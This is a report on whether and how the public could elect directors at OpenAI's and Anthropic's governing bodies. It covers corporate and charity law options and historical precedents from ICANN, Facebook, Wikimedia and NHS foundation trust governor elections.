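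In June 2025, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer 2025) proposed that an independent commission of AI experts could enforce the mission if the attorneys general did not. Dorff and Whitmer had both signed the April letter. A commission would have the technical knowledge that the attorneys general lack, but the public would have no vote on its members unless the commission's design included one.

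The law gives the public much less representation at Anthropic, which has never been a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust operates under section 3556 of title 12 of Delaware's code, which covers trusts with noncharitable purposes. The attorney general's ordinary authority over charities does not cover the trust, so no elected officer has a role there like the one Jennings and Bonta had at OpenAI.

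### Members and designators at a nonprofit

Neither Delaware nor California forbids a charity to let the public elect its board. Delaware largely leaves the matter to the organisation's certificate of incorporation and bylaws, which can create members, divide them into classes and let each class elect some or all of the directors. If the Foundation has no voting members, as its announcements suggest, its directors could create them without anyone else's consent. They would have to give Delaware "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". The changes that require 21 days' notice to California do not include a change in how the Foundation chooses its own directors.

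California's nonprofit law treats anyone with the right to vote for directors under the articles or bylaws as a member, whatever the organisation calls them. Members can also vote on some major changes, ask for records and, under certain conditions, sue in the organisation's name. Letting the public elect directors would therefore solve part of the standing problem, because the public would no longer depend entirely on the attorney general. With an electorate of millions, it would also expose the Foundation to lawsuits from anyone who could meet the conditions, including competitors' employees.

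California also has a simpler option, the designator, which is an outside person or body that the articles or bylaws entitle to name one or more directors. A designator is not a member and has none of a member's other rights, but it can usually remove a director it named. A city council, a university or a union can be a designator, and so could an organisation set up to run a public election and designate the winner. The voters would then choose a director without each of them having a member's rights.

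OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation, so California's rules on designators do not govern its board. The Foundation could write a similar right to designate directors into its own documents. A board that can grant a seat by changing its bylaws can usually take it away the same way, so the Foundation would need to protect that right, for example by requiring the designator's consent to any amendment.

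### Shares that elect directors

A public benefit corporation could use its stock to give voters a board seat. Delaware lets a company's charter give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, even if that class has no right to profits. OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T both work this way. A company could issue a similar share to an organisation that held public elections, which would then vote the share for the winner.

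At OpenAI Group this would need a charter amendment, which normally takes a vote of the board and then of the stockholders. The amendment would also need the Foundation's written approval under paragraph 7 and, if it reduced the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, 21 days' notice to California. Two-thirds of the stockholders could still remove a public director unless the amendment prevented it.

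At Anthropic, the board and stockholders would have to amend the charter as well, and the founders have a majority of the general vote. The trust would also have to agree if the new seat were taken from its four. The Foundation or Anthropic's trust could avoid these requirements by holding an election and appointing the winner to a seat it already fills. Only the Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees would have to agree to that, and they could change their minds before the next election.

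Owning stock can also bring the right to sue. Under sections 365 and 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting their balancing duty or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's offer price as $83, at which $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

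Investors can combine their holdings to reach that figure, so a campaign group with wealthy supporters could now sue over Anthropic's public benefit. It would probably lose, because directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and one that at least some sensible people would approve. In its April letter, the coalition also points out that the people who can sue are mostly those who profit if directors neglect the public.

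### Changing Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees could appoint a publicly elected candidate as a trustee, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about any new trustee. Requiring them to appoint elected candidates would mean amending the trust agreement.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that the trustees and the company's directors could amend the trust by themselves only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which they now have. Under those terms, the trust can now be amended only by the trustees and stockholders acting together or through the failsafe, which needs only a supermajority of stockholders. If those terms survived the stock market listing, adding a public trustee would require one of these two routes.

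The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of stock, and their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, a public trustee would keep the seat only as long as the founders and enough employees accepted the arrangement.

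A public trustee would have useful access to company information, because trustees can request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid plainly unreasonable expense.

| Change | Consent at OpenAI | Consent at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controlling body appoints a director whom the public has elected | Foundation's board | Trustees |
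| The public gains a right to elect members of the controlling body | Foundation's board, with advance notice to Delaware | Trustees and stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders alone |
| A new class of shares elects a company director | Foundation, company board and stockholders, with notice to California if Class N rights shrink | Company board and stockholders, and the trust if it would lose a seat |

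### Tax and stock exchange rules

Federal tax law would not prevent the Foundation from holding board elections. A charity must stay out of campaigns for public office, but a seat on its own board is not a public office. The Foundation could not give money or lend its name to any candidate who was also running for Congress or campaigning for a party.

An elected board might help OpenAI's nonprofit keep its tax status. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit was a public charity, which has looser rules than a private foundation. Private foundations generally cannot own more than 20% of a business's voting stock, and the OpenAI Foundation has 26% of OpenAI Group. When a charity gets less than a third of its support from the public, tax regulations allow other evidence that it is a public body, including whether its board represents the community. The regulations give a board elected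 by a broad membership as one example. The charity would still have to get at least a tenth of its support from the public, so elections alone would not protect its status as a public charity.

Stock exchange rules matter to Anthropic now and would matter to OpenAI Group if it listed. Nasdaq generally forbids a listed company to reduce the voting rights of its existing public stockholders by issuing stock with superior votes. Turning one of the three board seats that ordinary stockholders help fill into a public seat could break that rule, but turning one of the trust's four seats into a public seat should not. If the trust no longer elected a majority, however, Anthropic might stop being a "controlled company". It would then need an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei would have to leave the current one. Securities rules also limit what any director can tell supporters,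 so a public director could not privately brief voters on an unreleased model if they might trade on the information.

### What an elected director can promise

Suppose a candidate wins a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board by promising to vote against every new model until independent safety standards exist. A year later, the directors see evidence that a new model would find dangerous software flaws before criminals do, and that the risks of releasing it are small. If the director now believes the release would serve the mission, the law requires the director to vote for it, even if the voters still want the promise kept.

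The reason is the director's fiduciary duty. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Paragraph 5 of California's agreement likewise says the Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its public beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are all of humanity, including people who did not vote. Delaware courts have also long refused to enforce agreements that take away a director's duty to use their own judgment. A binding instruction from voters would do that, as would a pledge that the director felt unable to break.

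For the same reason, the Foundation could not lawfully promise to appoint whoever won an election. It could run the election, set conditions for candidates in advance and expect to appoint the winner, but its directors would have to be able to refuse an unsuitable winner, such as someone who worked for a competitor.

The duty differs from one board to another. On safety matters, a public director of OpenAI Group could ignore stockholders' returns and would have to ignore any other interest outside the mission. A director elected by ChatGPT users therefore could not approve a risky release on the grounds that users wanted it sooner. At Anthropic, the directors must balance profit against the public benefit, and the trust must use its powers to ensure that they do. A trustee elected by the public to protect it would therefore also have to consider investors' financial interests. The Standard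 reports that even if the trust's special stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The Sanders bill would have to override the ordinary duties by statute for its directors to serve different goals.

Voters could still give directors a looser mandate, because the mission is broad and courts rarely second-guess directors who are informed, honest and free of personal interest. Candidates could say how they understand the mission, which dangers worry them most and what evidence would persuade them to approve a release, and voters could choose the one whose judgment they trusted. Once elected, a director could lawfully follow their campaign platform for as long as they believed in it. They could also treat public opinion as evidence of what people consider a benefit, and explain their votes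 as far as confidentiality allowed. Voters could replace them at the next election.

If the public wants to forbid something outright, a golden share like the one in *Shared Code* would work better. The Foundation's right to refuse a sale of OpenAI Group already works in much the same way, since it holds even if the company's directors disagree. Lawyers could draft a similar right for an outside public body to block decisions such as removing the safety committee's power to halt a release.

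## What happened when internet users were given a vote?

The law would let a company or a charity give outsiders a vote, and three internet organisations have tried it with very large electorates. ICANN, the internet's naming body, held a worldwide election for five directors in 2000 and never held another. Facebook let its users vote on its policies from 2009 until 2012, when it took the right away. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has asked its volunteer editors to vote on board seats since 2004, though its board makes the appointments.

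### ICANN's worldwide election

The US government had ICANN set up in 1998 because it wanted to stop running the internet's address system. The work is technical, but adding a new address ending such as .info also affects trademark owners, companies that sell names and anyone who wants a web address. The plan was for a 19-member board with nine directors from industry and technical bodies, nine "at-large" directors for ordinary internet users, and the president. According to Heise's *ICANN*, the initial board had in effect appointed itself. Its chair, Esther Dyson, told Congress in July 1999 that electing the nine at-large directors was ICANN's highest priority.

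In November 1999 the board favoured an indirect system, in which users would elect a council, which would choose the directors. After campaigners objected, the board agreed in March 2000 to direct elections, but only for five of the nine seats, one for each region of the world. Four of the original directors would stay in the other seats for up to two years.

According to HPCwire (2000), anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could vote. Applicants filled in a form online, waited for a letter containing a PIN, activated their account on the website, and voted there in the first ten days of October. The letter made it harder for one person to register many times. Voters ranked up to seven candidates. A committee appointed by ICANN nominated some of them, and others could get on the ballot with endorsements from 2% of the region's activated members.

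ICANN expected at most 20,000 registrations but received 176,849, according to the At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001), and removed 33,043 for real or suspected fraud. ICANN's own announcement put the number of applications at just over 158,000, probably because it counted them at a different stage. Of the 143,806 remaining registrants, 76,183 activated their accounts and 34,035 voted. Those voters were 45% of the activated members but only about 0.01% of the people who could have registered.

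### The registration drives

In May 2000 ICANN published the number of registrations in each country. Japan had 338, far behind the United States and Germany and barely ahead of South Korea, and many people in Japan feared that their country would lose its only seat on the board. The response is the best-documented example of an organised campaign in a global online election. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), written by ten research teams independent of ICANN, describes how Japanese companies and industry associations set up the Japan ICANN Forum with strong support from the telecommunications ministry. Member companies emailed their employees, first asking them to register and later telling them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo's Japanese home page warned that the country's interests were at risk. By the end of July Japan had 38,931 registrations.

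The At-Large Study Committee quoted a Japanese researcher's account of an internal document from the electronics company Hitachi. The document set a target of 1,500 registrations, with three from each office and section, and managers were to report whether they had met it.

China's registrations rose from 41 to 33,670 over the same ten weeks. Its national internet registry apparently promoted the election on popular websites, and people who registered could enter a draw for a free computer. Taiwan's registrations rose from 18 to 9,193. Germany had 20,475 by the end of July, far more than its neighbours, but the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* attributes the rise there mostly to press coverage and to activists who already cared about internet policy.

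The surge overloaded ICANN's servers for much of July, so an unknown number of people elsewhere could not register. It also made the Asia-Pacific ballot harder to get on, because the 2% rule now meant 768 endorsements. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan fell three short. Japanese civil society groups, who had protested against the corporate campaign, also failed to get their candidate on the ballot. Masanobu Katoh, whom the Japanese government and several large companies supported, won the seat with 13,913 of the region's 17,745 votes.

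This was less clearly capture than ICANN's later statements suggest. Members of the Japan ICANN Forum had checked the rules and found nothing that forbade what they did. The independent researchers point out that until shortly before the election, Japanese employers and unions had routinely told people how to vote, and few thought it unfair. Political parties also work to get their supporters to the polls. The problem was that ICANN had no rules on campaigning, and few people in the region had heard of the organisation, so nationality was the easiest thing to vote on.

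Mail problems also affected the vote. Almost 10,000 of the PIN letters came back undelivered, more than 90% of them from Asia, where ICANN had addressed envelopes in the Latin alphabet even in countries that do not use it. The director of China's registry estimated that no more than 10% of the Chinese users who tried to take part succeeded. Katoh would probably have won anyway, given his lead, but nobody can know by how much.

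### Who won, and what the observers made of it

North American voters chose Karl Auerbach, a network engineer at Cisco who had accused ICANN's management of colluding with special interests, as InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names* reported. European voters chose Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that campaigns for civil liberties. Both had got on the ballot through members' endorsements, while candidates nominated by ICANN's committee won the other three regions. In Africa, Nii Quaynor won with 67 of 130 votes. Each vote there carried about 136 times the weight of one from Asia and the Pacific. ICANN had accepted that kind of imbalance so that each region would have a director.

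The Carter Center, which monitored the election, called the registration process "seriously flawed" but valid, and described the election as experimental. It found no sign that anyone had deliberately shut voters out, but nobody could properly check the list of voters. The Center's monitor, Chuck Costello, had helped to design the election as a member of ICANN's election committee, so he was not an outsider. He later became vice-chair of the At-Large Study Committee, which ICANN set up to decide what to do next.

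That committee, under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, concluded that ICANN could not run another election on this basis. It put the cost at $10.28 or more per vote, even with hundreds of hours of donated work. A technical adviser told it that 1,500 registrations had come from a single computer address, apparently in Japan, and that ICANN had accepted them because it could not check whether they were genuine. The committee proposed limiting the vote to people who owned a domain name and paid a membership fee. These members would elect six of 19 directors.

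The NGO and Academic ICANN Study looked at the same election and found most of the same faults, but recommended nearly the opposite. It proposed opening membership to anyone who registered and having nine elected seats instead of six. Its researchers thought better servers, translations, campaign rules and more time could fix much of what had gone wrong. They accepted that no available technology could stop a determined person from registering twice, and judged the posted letter a reasonable compromise.

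The two groups disagreed mainly about whom ICANN was for. Bildt's committee thought that most users wanted a stable internet and would tacitly accept any arrangement that provided one. It had some evidence that users were indifferent. It told ICANN's 143,789 registrants about its work, but only 100 people posted on its online forum, and six of them wrote more than half the messages. The independent researchers argued that people affected by ICANN's decisions should be represented, a version of the all-affected principle. On indifference, they argued that ICANN had given members nothing to do between elections, although many had told the researchers that they wanted a continuing role.

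### How the elections ended

In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, wrote in the *President's Report* (2002) that ICANN's mission included "no mandate to innovate new institutions of global democracy", and he called the at-large idea "noble but deeply unrealistic" (quoted in nettime's_roving_reporter, 2002). He wanted governments to vote on five at-large directors proposed by a nominating committee. The next month the board met in Accra and rejected global online elections among what it called an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters", according to ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002). Auerbach, who joined by telephone, wrote in his *Diary* (2002) that directors had seen most of that meeting's resolutions only a few hours before.

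A reform committee dropped Lynn's plan for governments to vote on directors, and the board adopted the committee's blueprint in June. Under bylaws that took effect in December 2002, a nominating committee drawn from ICANN's constituencies has chosen eight of the 15 voting directors. Internet users got an At-Large Advisory Committee, which appoints some of the nominating committee's members and at first had only a non-voting seat on the board. Since 2010, the user groups linked to the advisory committee have also chosen one voting director through a small body of electors.

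Bildt's committee had warned that if users elected only a third of the board, the other two-thirds could abolish the users' seats. It recommended requiring a supermajority for any such change, but ICANN never adopted that protection. The five elected directors on a board of 19 could not have stopped the change by themselves.

One of them, Auerbach, showed that a lone outsider could win access to ICANN's financial records, though he still lost his seat. InternetNews' *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy* reported that he spent more than a year trying to see the records, then sued for them successfully in a California court.

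### Facebook and the 30% rule

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users read them as a permanent claim on their posts and photographs. After protests, Facebook restored the old terms and promised users a say in future changes. If a proposal drew enough comments, users could vote on it. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

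| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009, on new terms that Facebook had drafted | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 75% in favour; Facebook adopted the terms |
| June 2012, on changes to its terms and data policy | 342,632 | 0.04% | Facebook treated the result as advice and did not follow it |
| December 2012, on changes that included ending the votes | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% against; Facebook went ahead |

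No Facebook vote came near the threshold for a binding result. The threshold rose with the number of users, from 60 million voters in 2009 to 300 million by December 2012. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in April 2009, although the site had five times as many users.

In April 2009, Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would lower the turnout threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported only that Facebook would consider doing so. The threshold was still 30% three years later.

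Turnout in the first vote, in 2009, fell far short of the required threshold, but Facebook honoured the result because users had backed what it wanted to do. Turnout also fell short in both 2012 votes, and that time Facebook used the threshold rule to disregard the results. Before the first vote closed, researchers had called the process "democracy theatre", suspecting that Facebook wanted the appearance of user involvement to deflect criticism. That was unfair to the 2009 documents, which Facebook had written in response to complaints, but it describes the 2012 votes fairly well.

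The company offered a different explanation. Elliot Schrage, its vice-president for communications, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that less than 1% of users had voted despite emails, news feed notices and wide press coverage. Facebook had also complained that counting comments to trigger a vote rewarded quantity over quality. More than 20,000 comments, a small number in a community of a billion, had forced the December vote (The Daily Dot, 2012).

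Schrage had a point about apathy. ICANN's voters had to fill in forms and wait for letters, whereas Facebook's users already had accounts and could vote in a few clicks, and almost none did. Brakman Reiser's prediction that most members will not vote held even when voting took little effort. But Facebook was partly responsible for the low turnout, because few people will compare two long legal documents when the result cannot count unless hundreds of millions of others also vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) accurately described the first vote in its headline. A lower threshold, such as one million votes, would have tested whether users cared.

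Facebook's users never elected its board, and after 2012 they did not vote on policy either. The company kept public comment periods and added online question-and-answer sessions. Its parent company, now called Meta, later used forums whose members it chose at random.

### Wikimedia's votes and the board's last word

The Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia, raises its money and employs its engineers, while unpaid volunteers write the articles. As of October 2025 its board had 12 trustees. The board chose five for their expertise, the community selected six, and one seat belonged to Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales. Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) explain in *The election that isn't* that the community's selections are legally recommendations, which the board can refuse. The Foundation's first bylaws provided for members, but the board abolished membership in 2006, so no editor has a legal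 right to choose a trustee.

In recent elections, editors could vote if they had made at least 300 edits across Wikimedia's sites and at least 20 in roughly the six months before the vote, unless several of the sites had blocked their account. Staff and some software contributors could vote too. Since 2021 voters have ranked the candidates. If a voter's favourite is eliminated or has more votes than needed to win, all or part of the vote passes to the next choice, so a sizeable minority can win one of several seats. Close to 6,900 people voted in 2021, about a tenth of those eligible, and nearly 6,000 voted in 2024.

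Affiliates, such as the national chapters, used to fill two of the six seats themselves. Since 2022 they have instead shortened the list of candidates when it is too long, and editors have voted on those who remain.

### The removal of an elected trustee

James Heilman, a Canadian emergency doctor who had written much of Wikipedia's medical content, won a seat in the 2015 vote. That December the board removed him by eight votes to two, with Heilman casting one of the two votes against. The trustees said the board could not govern effectively without mutual confidence. Heilman said they had removed him partly for demanding more openness about the Knowledge Engine, a proposed search project. The executive director resigned two months later after a staff revolt over the project and her leadership. Her resignation does not prove that Heilman was right, but it suggests there were grounds for his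 questions.

The trustees had used their legal power to overrule the voters, and they filled Heilman's seat with the next candidate from the 2015 results. Heilman stood again in 2017 and won, and this time the board appointed him and let him serve.

### The 2025 candidate list

Ten years after Heilman's removal, the board stepped in before the vote. Seventeen people applied for two seats, twelve met the formal conditions, and the affiliates shortlisted six. On 10 August 2025 the *Jerusalem Post* attacked one of the six, Ravan al-Taie, an Iraqi volunteer, over posts about the war in Gaza. She later said the article had distorted her words through bad translations from Arabic. On 21 August the Foundation postponed voting from late August to October and announced that it would hold the candidates' background checks and interviews before the vote instead of after it, as was usual.

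On 1 October the board adopted a new policy for reviewing candidates, which allowed it to consider reputational risk. Two days later it published a ballot of four names that left out Al-Taie and Lane Rasberry, a long-standing editor. The board's announcement did not name either of them or explain its decision. Rasberry said the Foundation had told him he lacked experience of collective decision-making in the wiki community and had offered him training for a future election. Samuel Klein, a former trustee, replied that 15 years and 60,000 edits involved a great deal of collective decision-making.

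The board had some reason to check candidates before the vote. Rejecting someone at that stage is less insulting to voters than refusing to appoint the winner, and trustees have a legal duty to consider harm to the Foundation. The way the board did it is harder to defend. It adopted the rules in the week before the vote, applied them at once to people whom the affiliates had already shortlisted, and gave no public reasons even though Rasberry had agreed to any disclosure. The board's decision was unanimous, with no objection from elected trustees, and two of the three members of the committee that reviewed the candidates held community seats.

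More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia organisations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many promised to boycott the vote. Experienced observers nevertheless thought participation was close to that of earlier years. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, suggested that the Foundation call the process a selection or a consultation instead of an election. Kolbe and his colleagues, who write for *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, disclosed that a member of its team was personally involved in the dispute but had no part in the article. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025), a separate account, also describes the election as unlike any before it.

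### What each organisation promised and what it kept

| Organisation | Promised | Delivered | What was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICANN | Nine elected directors out of 19 | Five, in one election | An advisory committee and, since 2010, one director chosen by user groups |
| Facebook | Binding votes on policy at 30% turnout | Three votes, none binding under the rule | Comment periods |
| Wikimedia | At first, members and a majority of community trustees | Regular votes since 2004, with one winner removed and two candidates struck off | Six seats of 12, subject to the board's approval |

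Wikimedia has retreated as well. In December 2020 the board removed the words "community voting" from its bylaws, along with the rule that community and affiliate trustees must form a majority, not counting Wales's seat. A narrower version now applies only when the board appoints a trustee of its own choosing. Wales had argued during the debate that the board's biggest problem was too little community control, not too little expertise, but the change passed unanimously.

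### Why Wikimedia's votes lasted

Wikimedia has a smaller and better-defined electorate than the other two, and that probably helped. An edit history shows that a voter cares about the project, and it makes cheating slow, because each false voter would need 300 edits that other editors can inspect. It also costs nothing to collect, whereas ICANN spent heavily on letters and still threw out nearly a fifth of its registrations. But a better electorate cannot fully explain the difference, because Bildt's committee offered ICANN's board a narrower one, with fees and a check on domain ownership, and the board turned it down. Turnout does not explain it either, since 45 percent of ICANN's activated members voted, more than four times Wikimedia's share in 2021.

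In these three cases, boards were less tolerant of elections when fewer seats depended on them. Wikimedia's voters have a say in half the board, ICANN's chose about a quarter of it, and Facebook's chose nobody. Facebook dropped its vote after less than four years, even though a company would presumably find it easiest to keep a vote that decided almost nothing.

The board's veto power is a more plausible explanation for why some elections lasted. Wikimedia's trustees could remove Heilman or shorten a ballot without ending the elections. ICANN's board had no similar option, and it replaced the whole system after critics won seats through the endorsement route. But Facebook's 30% rule gave it an even more effective veto, which it used twice in 2012 before abolishing the votes. An unwilling board may need a veto to keep holding elections, but having one was not enough at Facebook.

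Facebook and ICANN lacked a reason to keep these voters happy. Wikimedia cannot produce an encyclopedia without its editors, who can legally copy Wikipedia and continue it elsewhere, as a group of Spanish-speaking contributors did in 2002. Facebook's users could leave only one at a time, and few did. When Lynn listed the participants essential to ICANN, he named infrastructure providers, major users, technical experts and governments. He placed individual internet users among the many others with an interest. OpenAI's employees had the same kind of leverage in 2023 as Wikipedia's editors, but most people affected by AI have as little as Facebook's users did.

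Three organisations that differ in so many ways cannot prove this, and the editors' hold on Wikimedia has limits. The 2025 boycott did not put either candidate back on the ballot. By August 2026 the Foundation was considering stricter conditions for candidates, including an account at least four years old and experience in governance or community roles. Ordinary editors without an existing office would be unable to stand, according to The Signpost (2026), though they could still vote.

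## What happened when hospitals, broadcasters and membership charities let the public elect their boards?

Wikimedia's board can refuse the people its editors choose. Members of English hospital trusts have had firmer rights, because Parliament wrote their elections into law and no hospital board can cancel them. But a Bill now before Parliament would end those elections in 2027, after 23 years.

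### How the hospital elections work

In 2003 Tony Blair's Labour government passed a law to free successful hospitals from day-to-day control by ministers. The new bodies, called NHS foundation trusts, were each a "public benefit corporation", meaning here a public body without stockholders. With ministers stepping back, someone else had to oversee the boards, and the government gave part of that job to local people. Hansard (2003), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that the House of Lords struck out the clause creating the trusts, the Commons put it back, and the government made a late concession by raising the minimum number of staff representatives to three.

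Residents of the area a trust serves can join it as members for free. These members elect governors, and staff elect their own in a separate constituency. Some trusts have a third constituency for patients and their carers. Local councils, universities and charities appoint a few more governors, but governors elected by the public and patients must make up more than half of the council of governors.

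The governors are unpaid and do not sit on the board. They appoint the chair and the other non-executive directors, who work part-time and have no management job, and set their pay. Three-quarters of the governors must vote to remove any of these directors. The non-executive directors choose the chief executive, with the governors' approval. A 2012 law required governors to hold the non-executive directors to account and gave governors a vote on mergers and other large transactions.

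Members elect the board indirectly. They vote for governors, who vote for directors, who help choose the chief executive. Oddly, the chair of the board also chairs the council of governors, so governors are supposed to supervise the person who runs their meetings.

### Who took part

By the early 2010s the trusts had roughly two million members, including staff, whom many trusts enrolled automatically. This was far more than ICANN's 143,806 registrants but far fewer than the number of people who use the hospitals. King's College Hospital in London has more than 20,000 voting members and treats about a million patients a year, according to *Labour must not weaken democratic accountability in the NHS* (2026), a LabourList article by a public governor there.

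Most members do not vote. Results published by individual trusts commonly show turnout between 5% and 25%, and often only one candidate stands for a seat and wins without a ballot. Caroline Johnson, the Conservative spokeswoman and an opponent of abolition, conceded to the committee of MPs examining the Bill that there had "not been huge interest" in some of the elections, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026), a transcript of the debate.

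It is harder to say who the governors are, because no trust has to publish figures and there are no national ones. The government's equality impact assessment, *Health Bill* (2026), reports hearing that governors tend to be older and perhaps better off, which would be unsurprising for unpaid work with daytime meetings. Its one numerical example is about members rather than governors. At Kent Community Health, about 40% of the members who gave their age were over 60, compared with about 33% of the county's population aged 15 and over. That gap is modest, and smaller than in many local elections.

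### What the governors achieved

The assessment cites academic research in concluding that the impact of governors "may have been variable". In one study, Allen and colleagues followed four trusts for three years and found that some governors did not feel able to hold their trust to account. In another, published in 2019, Millar and colleagues drew on interviews and observed meetings at four trusts. They described the governors as something of a conscience for the hospitals, but thought that their role was largely symbolic and mostly helped to legitimise what executives had already decided. Eight case studies out of more than 140 trusts cannot show how common this was, but they fit the complaints that Peter Prinsley, a Labour MP, described in the committee. He said governors had told him they had little influence, and he asked a Conservative MP for an example of governors changing what a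 trust did, but the MP did not offer one.

The governor writing for LabourList gives two examples of useful work. One colleague spent nine months photographing parking problems until the trust fixed them, and the writer helped build links between a hospital and local schools. A volunteer on an advisory panel could also have done these things.

Hospital managers see more value in governors' formal powers. *Beyond Councils of Governors* (2026), published by NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reports what chairs, directors and company secretaries said at one of its events. They thought governors were most useful as a check on the board, particularly on executive pay and the choice of non-executive directors, and weaker at gathering patients' views. During the Covid pandemic, they said, staff governors gave some boards early warning of pressure on the wards. But governors get little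 training, and at some trusts their reports from visits disappeared into what participants called a "black hole". Governors' usefulness depended heavily on whether the board wanted to listen. These were the opinions of people who chose to attend one event, not the results of a survey, but managers had no obvious reason to overstate the value of the people supervising them.

### Mid Staffordshire

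The worst failure of the period happened at Stafford Hospital, where patients went without food, water and clean bedding in the years before 2009. The trust that ran the hospital became an NHS foundation trust in February 2008, while this was happening, with a council that included elected governors and had the power to dismiss the chair.

Relatives and the Healthcare Commission, rather than the council, exposed what was happening. The relatives were led by Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital. The Commission, then the regulator of care quality, investigated the hospital's high death rates and published its findings in March 2009. The chair resigned just before the report came out, and the regulator of foundation trusts, rather than the governors, appointed a temporary replacement.

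In 2013, the public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis recommended keeping governors and strengthening their role. It proposed that each trust publish an agreed description of what its governors do, and that governors answer to the whole public instead of only to members. It also called for better training for governors and access to outside advice on standards of care.

Stafford's governors had been in office for barely a year, so the case is weak evidence of what an experienced council would have done. Professional regulators also missed the problem, and one of them had just approved the trust's promotion. Still, the case shows that a power to dismiss directors is of little use to people who depend on those directors for information. Brakman Reiser made the same point about the members of American charities, most of whom have less time and poorer access than the governors had.

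### The plan to end the requirement

Keir Starmer's Labour government announced in its 10-Year Health Plan of July 2025 that it would remove the requirement for governors. The Health Bill it introduced in May 2026 goes further. Members and constituencies would also lose their legal standing, and according to NHS Providers' *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors*, no trust could choose to keep a council with its present powers. The trusts would no longer be public benefit corporations in law, and most of the governors' powers would go to the Secretary of State for Health, a government minister.

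| What governors do now | Who would do it under the Bill |
| --- | --- |
| Appoint, remove and set the pay of the chair and non-executive directors | Secretary of State |
| Approve the choice of chief executive | Nobody outside the board; the non-executive directors would appoint alone |
| Agree changes to the trust's constitution, along with the board | Secretary of State, on the trust's proposal |
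| Approve mergers, takeovers, splits and closure of the trust | Secretary of State |
| Approve a rise of 5% or more in income from outside the NHS | Secretary of State |

Ministers say the present model is too uniform for trusts as different as a city teaching hospital and an ambulance service. The government's fact sheet, also titled *Health Bill* (2026), adds that governors duplicate the work of NHS England, the national body that checks trusts' plans and performance. The Bill would abolish NHS England too. In place of governors, each trust would design its own way of hearing from patients and staff, and inspectors would judge how well it worked.

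The assessment also records a complaint from some trusts that governors were "encumbering boards looking to take difficult but necessary decisions". This seems to conflict with the complaint that governors have no influence, but both could be true at different trusts, or governors could have enough power to delay a decision but not enough to improve it. The government has not published evidence that would show which explanation is right. It also accepts that it cannot predict whether the new arrangements will represent patients better, because the Bill does not specify what they must be.

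### The objections

Almost everyone quoted opposing the Bill admits that the elections were flawed. People at the NHS Providers event would have preferred reform, and they worried that patient panels without legal powers would "lack teeth". At Leicestershire Partnership, one of the trusts they studied as a model, the paid patient representatives deliberately have no governance role.

A second objection concerns the minister's new power. Helen Morgan, the Liberal Democrat health spokeswoman, told the committee that the Secretary of State would be responsible for appointing 143 chairs and roughly 1,000 other non-executive directors. She feared delays and, under a less scrupulous minister, boards full of political allies, so she wanted civil servants to make the appointments. The NHS Alliance, which speaks for health service organisations, said in written evidence that moving the appointments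 to the minister "compromises that autonomy" which the government says it wants trusts to have. The King's Fund, a health think tank, sees a risk that a Bill meant to devolve power will centralise it.

Karin Smyth, the health minister, answered that ministers are accountable to Parliament and that the public chooses who governs. Her argument is close to Himmelreich's about AI, and it has the same weakness as relying on an elected attorney general, because voters cannot use a general election to object to the chair of one hospital. Governors' elections had low turnout, but they were only about the hospital.

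No party in the committee fought very hard for the councils. Amendments to keep them were on the order paper, but no MP moved them, and the clause passed on 30 June without a counted vote, according to TheyWorkForYou. The Bill finished its Commons stages in early September, judging by the dates on the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) for MPs. Collis (2026) noted in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control* that it was due to resume in the Lords on 13 October. It was still there in mid-November, according to the law firm Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026).

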